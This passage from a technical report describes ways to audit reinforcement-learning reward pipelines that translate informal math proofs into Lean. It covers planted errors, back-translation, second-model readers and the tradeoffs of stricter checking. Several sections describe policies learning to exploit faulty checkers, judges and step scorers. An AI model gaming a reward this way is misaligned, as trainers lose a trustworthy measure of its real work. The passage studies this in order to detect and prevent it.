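Contradictory premises also lay behind 28 of the correct changes, where the answer happened to be "true". Canoğlu and Qara calculate that refusing to change a verdict in such cases would raise the precision of the changes on their hardest dataset from 78.4% to 96.4%, but lower overall accuracy by 1.5 points because the system would lose these lucky answers. Someone who only wants correct answers might keep them, but a trainer has more reason to give them up, since any reasoning passes when the premises contradict each other. When the training problems are known theorems, the conclusion is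 always true, so every such pass looks like a success.

A test for contradictions would still miss the example with 16, because its assumptions are consistent when k = 0. It is safer to require a proof of each step before later steps can use it, and to withhold the reward if any step remains unproved. Pistis checks steps in this order. FaithSieve needs this protection less because it reports only the first error, so it doesn't matter whether later steps pass.

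## Measuring repairs in a reward pipeline and avoiding translation

Checking every step as strictly as Pistis or FaithSieve takes a lot of compute, and a trainer may already have a simpler pipeline. An audit can estimate how often that pipeline rewards invalid proofs. If the rate is too high, the trainer can switch to a design that doesn't translate finished proofs into Lean.

The table lists five possible audits. None of the studies described here ran any of these audits on a live reward, but researchers have tried versions of several on translations or verdicts.

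| Audit | Status | Repairs it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Plant errors in proofs | Tried on formalizers | All three kinds, if the planted errors are varied enough |
| Submit an empty proof or a proof of another theorem | Proposal, with one small related test on a theorem prover | Replacement proofs |
| Compare the first translation with the accepted one | Proposal | Any kind, if Lean's errors prompted the repair |
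| Translate the Lean back into English | Tried on theorem statements, program contracts and single proof steps | Step corrections and replacement proofs, and gap filling if the added argument is visible |
| Have a second model read the informal proof | Tried as a way to reach verdicts | All three kinds, without telling them apart |

### Planting errors

The trainer takes theorems like those in the training set, inserts an error into a proof of each, and runs the altered proofs through the whole pipeline. The share that earns a reward estimates s, the chance that an invalid proof passes. Running the unaltered proofs gives an estimate of t, the chance that a valid proof passes. A trainer could start from the 1,595 altered proofs that Gui and colleagues made to test translations.

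Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example of what this audit could find with a recent model. They gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles, and it returned a correct proof with the right factors.

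If 30 of 200 planted-error proofs pass, the estimated pass rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 21%. If 30% of the policy's proofs are valid and 80% of valid proofs pass, then about 70% of the rewarded proofs are valid, with a range of 62% to 76% across the interval. Halving the width of the interval would take about 800 planted-error proofs. Even if none of the 200 had passed, the true pass rate could be nearly 2%.

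This interval assumes 200 independent results. If the 200 proofs came from planting eight errors in each of 25 theorems, they would provide less information, because the formalizer can prove some theorems whatever the text contains. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight attempts at the same problem. With that much correlation, the 200 proofs would provide about as much information as 42 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 7% to 29%.

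Some altered proofs may still be valid under the trainer's standard, for instance if the change amounts to a typo. Suppose 20 of the 200 are still valid and 16 of those pass. Then only 14 of the 180 invalid proofs pass, a rate of 8% instead of 15%. Someone therefore has to grade the altered proofs before the test.

Planted errors can also differ from the policy's own. Gui and colleagues planted errors by changing one number or symbol, or by deleting one reason. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that unjustified assumptions were the most common type among the errors they collected from models' own proof attempts. A formalizer may fill gaps more often than it restores wrong numbers, as ProofBridge did, so a test with only wrong numbers could underestimate the repair rate. Trainers can reduce this problem by planting several kinds of error and reporting a rate for each. They also need experts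 to grade a sample of the policy's rewarded proofs.

### Submitting an empty or unrelated proof

An easier test is to give the formalizer a theorem with no proof, or with a proof of a different theorem. The formalizer has no relevant argument to translate, so any file that Lean accepts contains a proof the formalizer supplied itself. The test identifies theorems on which the policy could earn a reward without any reasoning. The trainer can drop these theorems or judge their proofs another way.

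*MechMath* reports the closest existing test, in which its system solved three of four Putnam problems without an informal proof. If the pipeline rejects blank answers, an unrelated proof is a better test than an empty one, because the filter would hide the system's ability to produce a proof without translating the one it was given.

The result can be too high, because a formalizer that proves a theorem when given no proof might still follow a flawed one faithfully. It can also be too low, because a flawed proof might contain a hint that lets the formalizer repair it even though it can't prove the theorem alone. The test can't detect step corrections, because there are no relevant steps to correct.

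Comparing pass rates across several inputs shows more clearly how much the formalizer relies on the proof it is given. Suppose the pass rate is 90% with sound proofs, 75% with flawed ones and 60% with unrelated ones. The formalizer can then prove at least 60% of the theorems without help from the text, and flawed proofs raise the pass rate by another 15 points.

### Comparing the first and accepted translations

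The trainer can save the successive drafts that a compiler feedback loop produces. The audit lists the intermediate claims in the first draft and checks whether each is still in the accepted file. In the earlier example of step correction, the first draft has (2k + 1)² − 1 = 4k² + 2k, while the accepted file has 4k² + 4k on the right-hand side.

Evidence from two systems suggests that this comparison would find real repairs. The feedback loop caused 12 of the unfaithful translations that Guo and colleagues found in their tutoring system. *Sage* (2026), which translates theorem statements, reports that models trying only to make Lean code compile often delete hypotheses or make them trivial. Its system therefore gives the model feedback on meaning along with Lean's errors.

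The comparison misses any repair that the formalizer makes in its first draft, including most of those that Gui and colleagues recorded.

Flagging revisions will also raise many false alarms, because most revisions fix technical problems. Lean can help sort them by testing whether the old and new claims are equivalent. If the formalizer replaced a false claim with a true one, the test will fail and reveal the change. But any two true claims are logically equivalent, so if the formalizer replaced one true claim with a completely different one, a strong prover could still prove them equivalent, and the test would miss the change.

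### Translating the Lean back into English

This audit asks one model to describe the Lean proof in English without seeing the informal proof. A judge then compares the description with the informal proof. If the first model could see the informal proof, its description might follow that text instead of the Lean.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on theorem statements in three proof assistants and on Dafny contracts, which specify what a program must do. One contract was for a program that removes the first element of a list, but it specified removing the last. The model that saw only the contract described it as removing the last element, and the judge detected the difference.

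The benchmark contains 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal versions. About a third of the formal versions are harmless rewrites, such as a double negation, so a judge can't do well just by noticing edits. An audit of proofs would need similar controls.

Amster and colleagues score each method by averaging the share of faithful versions it accepts and the share of mismatches it catches. A single model given both the original requirement and the version being checked scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, depending on the language. Blind back-translation scored between 87.9% and 93.1%. Its advantage over the single model shrank by 0.8 to 3.0 points when the back-translator was also given the original requirement.

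These averages are less encouraging for detecting repairs, because most of the improvement came from accepting faithful versions more often. On Lean, blind back-translation caught 88.4% of mismatches, while a single model given a list of harmless rewrites and common errors caught 95.9%. The advantage of back-translation also shrank with stronger judges. With the strongest judge, a variant that also showed the judge the formal version was within a point of the single model.

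The comparison needs a rule for which differences matter. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) checks for implication in both directions between the original statement and the back-translation. It accepts a Lean version that is stronger than the original, which is reasonable for a theorem because proving the stronger version also proves the original. When the Lean version of a step in a policy's proof is stronger than the step itself, the difference may be a repair, so an audit would have to report it.

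In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate Texas statutes into logic, back into English, and into logic again, then use a solver to check whether the two logical versions are equivalent. They treat equivalence as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful translation, because the two versions can share a meaning that differs from the statute's.

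Errors in the back-translation can also hide a repair. Of the 40 steps that LeanSide handled unfaithfully, three had errors in both the translation into Lean and the translation back into English, and one more had an error only in the translation back.

Whole proofs are harder to audit this way than statements because a Lean proof can omit steps. If `linarith` proves the conclusion directly, the back-translator has no intermediate equation to describe. The judge should report the missing step as a difference, but faithful translations also merge steps, so a strict judge would reject many of them.

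A model can also compare a paper directly with its Lean version. OpenAI has published a proof, with a Lean version, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to compare one lemma in the paper with the Lean code. In about three and a half minutes, it found that the paper's bound needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five and uses a different infinite series. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Their prompt identified the lemma they were concerned about, so the example doesn't show that a model could find the mismatch unprompted if given the whole paper.

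### Having a second model read the informal proof

Another model can judge the informal proof without seeing the Lean file. If Lean accepted the file but that model rejects the informal proof, the formalizer may have repaired it. This works for any kind of repair, including ones that leave no trace in the Lean file. It also works on the policy's own proofs, so the trainer doesn't have to plant errors.

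The reader's mistakes have to be taken into account. In the FaithSieve tests, a model judging proofs directly rejected 22% of valid proofs and 96% of invalid ones. If a reader with those rates rejected 40% of the rewarded proofs, the share that is really invalid would be

(0.40 − 0.22) / (0.96 − 0.22) ≈ 24%.

Without the correction, the trainer would greatly overestimate the number of false-positive rewards. The correction is accurate only if the two rates are, and they may be different for the policy's proofs.

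Adding readers helps less than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that four commercial models all mislabelled the same 26 of 200 proofs, although some of these disagreements came from the labelling rules. Gupta and Joshi also describe judges that approved a response consisting only of a colon. Using the reader for audits but not for the reward keeps the policy from learning to exploit such weaknesses.

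### Repeating the audit

An audit applies only to the pipeline that the trainer tested. A new formalizer may prove more theorems or respond differently to errors, so the trainer should repeat the audit after each upgrade. Changes to the prompt, the search tools or Lean's library can have the same effect.

The number of attempts also has to match the real pipeline, because every retry gives the formalizer another chance to repair the proof.

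The rate can also change while the formalizer stays the same, because the policy changes during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They cite a checker whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. That study didn't involve reinforcement learning, and Gupta and Joshi note that direct evidence from training is scarce.

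They also describe a policy trained against a model that scored individual reasoning steps. When the researchers reworded the policy's answers, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared. A trainer could similarly reword informal proofs before giving them to a formalizer. A large drop in the pass rate would suggest that the policy had learned wording that helps the formalizer, though it could also mean that the rewording made valid proofs harder to translate.

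### Writing the prose and the Lean together

Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't predict how often a formalizer will fail on ordinary exercises. A pipeline can avoid much of the difficulty by not translating finished proofs.

In *LeanPRM*, one model writes each step in prose and Lean together and never receives Lean's output. In one proof, the model wrote an algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient, and Lean rejected it. If the model had received an error message, it could have corrected the coefficient, and the dataset would have lost a genuine mistake.

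After Lean checks the proof, a second model decides whether any failure is mathematical or only syntactic. It is allowed to patch a syntax error once, without changing the mathematics. Both this patch and the second model's check that the prose matches the Lean leave a small opportunity for repair. A step can also pass if its claim is true but its stated reason is wrong, because the Lean may use a different reason.

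The final collection contains 10,634 proofs, 6,370 labelled correct and 4,264 incorrect. It also has labels on 152,005 steps. No human labelled any of the proofs or steps. If a proof fails, the first failing step and every step after it count as incorrect.

In the blind audit described earlier, the auditor disputed the label on 1 of 52 proofs marked correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 marked incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then had the auditor examine failing steps of different types. For failures such as a misused tactic, it judged 77% to 93% of the steps mathematically sound, so they removed all proofs whose first failure was of this kind. But it also judged 13 of 30 steps sound in the two most common classes of mathematical error, so the remaining "incorrect" labels are still unreliable.

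Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used this collection to train verifiers that read only prose. A verifier earned most of its reward for labelling steps correctly and the rest for its overall verdict. For comparison, they trained a model the same way on PRM800K, a collection of human-labelled solution steps for problems with final answers. Each benchmark in the table has its own accuracy measure, on a scale from 0 to 100.

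| Verifier | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 42.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 43.3 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 47.4 | 74.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 80.3 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 47.6 | 84.5 |

Training on LeanPRM gave better results than training on PRM800K on every benchmark except ProcessBench. The researchers suspect that ProcessBench is an exception because it doesn't penalize a missing justification unless it affects the solution's validity. The small verifier still trailed Claude Opus 5 on every benchmark. When it chose among 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

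This verifier doesn't translate the proof, so using it as a reward could not cause a silent repair. It could still make mistakes, and a policy could learn to exploit them. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest using it as a reward but have evaluated only its verdicts.

A policy could also write both the prose and the Lean during training, so that Lean checks the policy's own work, as in ordinary theorem proving. But the policy would have to learn Lean and would lose rewards for technical mistakes. The pipeline would also need to check that the prose matches the Lean, or the policy could pair a bad explanation with a good formal proof.

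### Rewriting proofs in structured prose

Barkallah and colleagues still rewrite proofs but do not use Lean. Each block in their pseudo-formalized proofs states its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, so a model can check it separately.

This separation can make errors easier to see. In one olympiad solution, an earlier result showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative, but a later step used this as if all nonzero members had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The checker detected the mistake when it compared the earlier result with the block that used it.

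The rewriting model could repair a proof just as a formalizer can, so its instructions tell it not to "silently fix" anything. Several further steps guard against errors introduced by the rewrite:

1. A model compares each block with the original proof and looks for added arguments, missing content, and claims that have become stronger or weaker.
2. If it finds a discrepancy, the rewriter tries again, up to three attempts in total. If the last version still has a discrepancy, the system uses it anyway.
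3. After checking the blocks, another model returns to the original proof. It discards errors that came only from the rewrite and looks for errors that the rewrite hid.

On olympiad and Putnam problems, removing the comparison in step 1 reduced accuracy only slightly and lowered the cost by about a quarter. Removing the review in step 3 made the method worse than asking a model to judge the original proof. Returning to the original proof therefore mattered more than perfecting the rewrite. A Lean pipeline that checks only whether the file compiles has no equivalent of this final review.

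The researchers compared their method's verdicts with those of direct judging on three collections. On 200 competition proofs, both methods found about 90% of the incorrect steps after eight runs, but their method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps. On 100 research papers with known errors, their method found more errors than direct judging, but both missed roughly 40% after eight runs. On 16 research-level proofs in which expert referees had identified 24 errors, a single run of their method found 66% of them, compared with 54% for direct judging. About three-quarters of the errors each method reported on these proofs were real.

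Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write proofs in this format from the start. That would remove the rewriting step, which can introduce repairs, but a language model would still have to judge each block.

### The price of stricter checks

The table compares how often several systems accept valid and invalid proofs. Each row uses different proofs, except that Gemini and ProofFlow translated the same ones in Gui and colleagues' tests. A lenient grader might accept some of the edited proofs in those two rows.

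| System | What the figures measure | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lean's acceptance of translations | 46% | 49% |
| ProofFlow | Lean's acceptance of translations | 27% | 17% |
| LeanSide | Verdicts on student proofs | 73% | At most 40% |
| LeanPRM, before filtering | Labels, judged by a model | About 69% | About 3% |
| FaithSieve | Verdicts on olympiad proofs | 91% | 4% |

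The LeanPRM figures are estimates that apply the audit's rates to the whole unfiltered collection and assume that the auditor was always right.

ProofFlow accepts far fewer valid proofs than Gemini, but a reward based on it would still be more informative because it accepts even fewer invalid ones. FaithSieve did well on both measures but used much more computation.

How strict a check should be also depends on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose a lenient check accepts 90% of valid proofs and 30% of invalid ones, while a strict check accepts 50% and 5%. By the earlier measure of GRPO's signal, the lenient check is better when 70% of the policy's proofs are valid (1.3 against 0.9), but the strict check is better when only 5% are valid (1.7 against 1.3). In the 5% case, however, more than half of all groups of eight would contain no proof that passes the strict check, and the policy would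 learn nothing from those groups.

Barkallah and colleagues make their method stricter by running it several times and rejecting a proof if any run finds an error. If one run wrongly rejected 5% of valid proofs, eight independent runs would reject about 34%. Real runs tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so they would probably reject fewer valid proofs than independent runs would, but also catch fewer flawed ones.

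A trainer could also require approval from both Lean and a second reader. The strong formalizer from the earlier example passes 95% of valid proofs and 80% of invalid ones. If a reader accepts 78% of valid proofs and 4% of invalid ones, and the two make independent mistakes, the combination accepts about 74% of valid proofs and 3% of invalid ones. The reader alone rejects almost as many invalid proofs and accepts more valid ones. The Lean check therefore adds little to the reader's judgement when a formalizer repairs most flawed proofs.

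Running a resource-intensive check only occasionally may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the policy had learned to exploit a faulty checker. Switching to an accurate checker every tenth training step delayed progress instead of stalling it permanently. Preventing a complete collapse required an accurate check every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the text that exploited the faulty checker.
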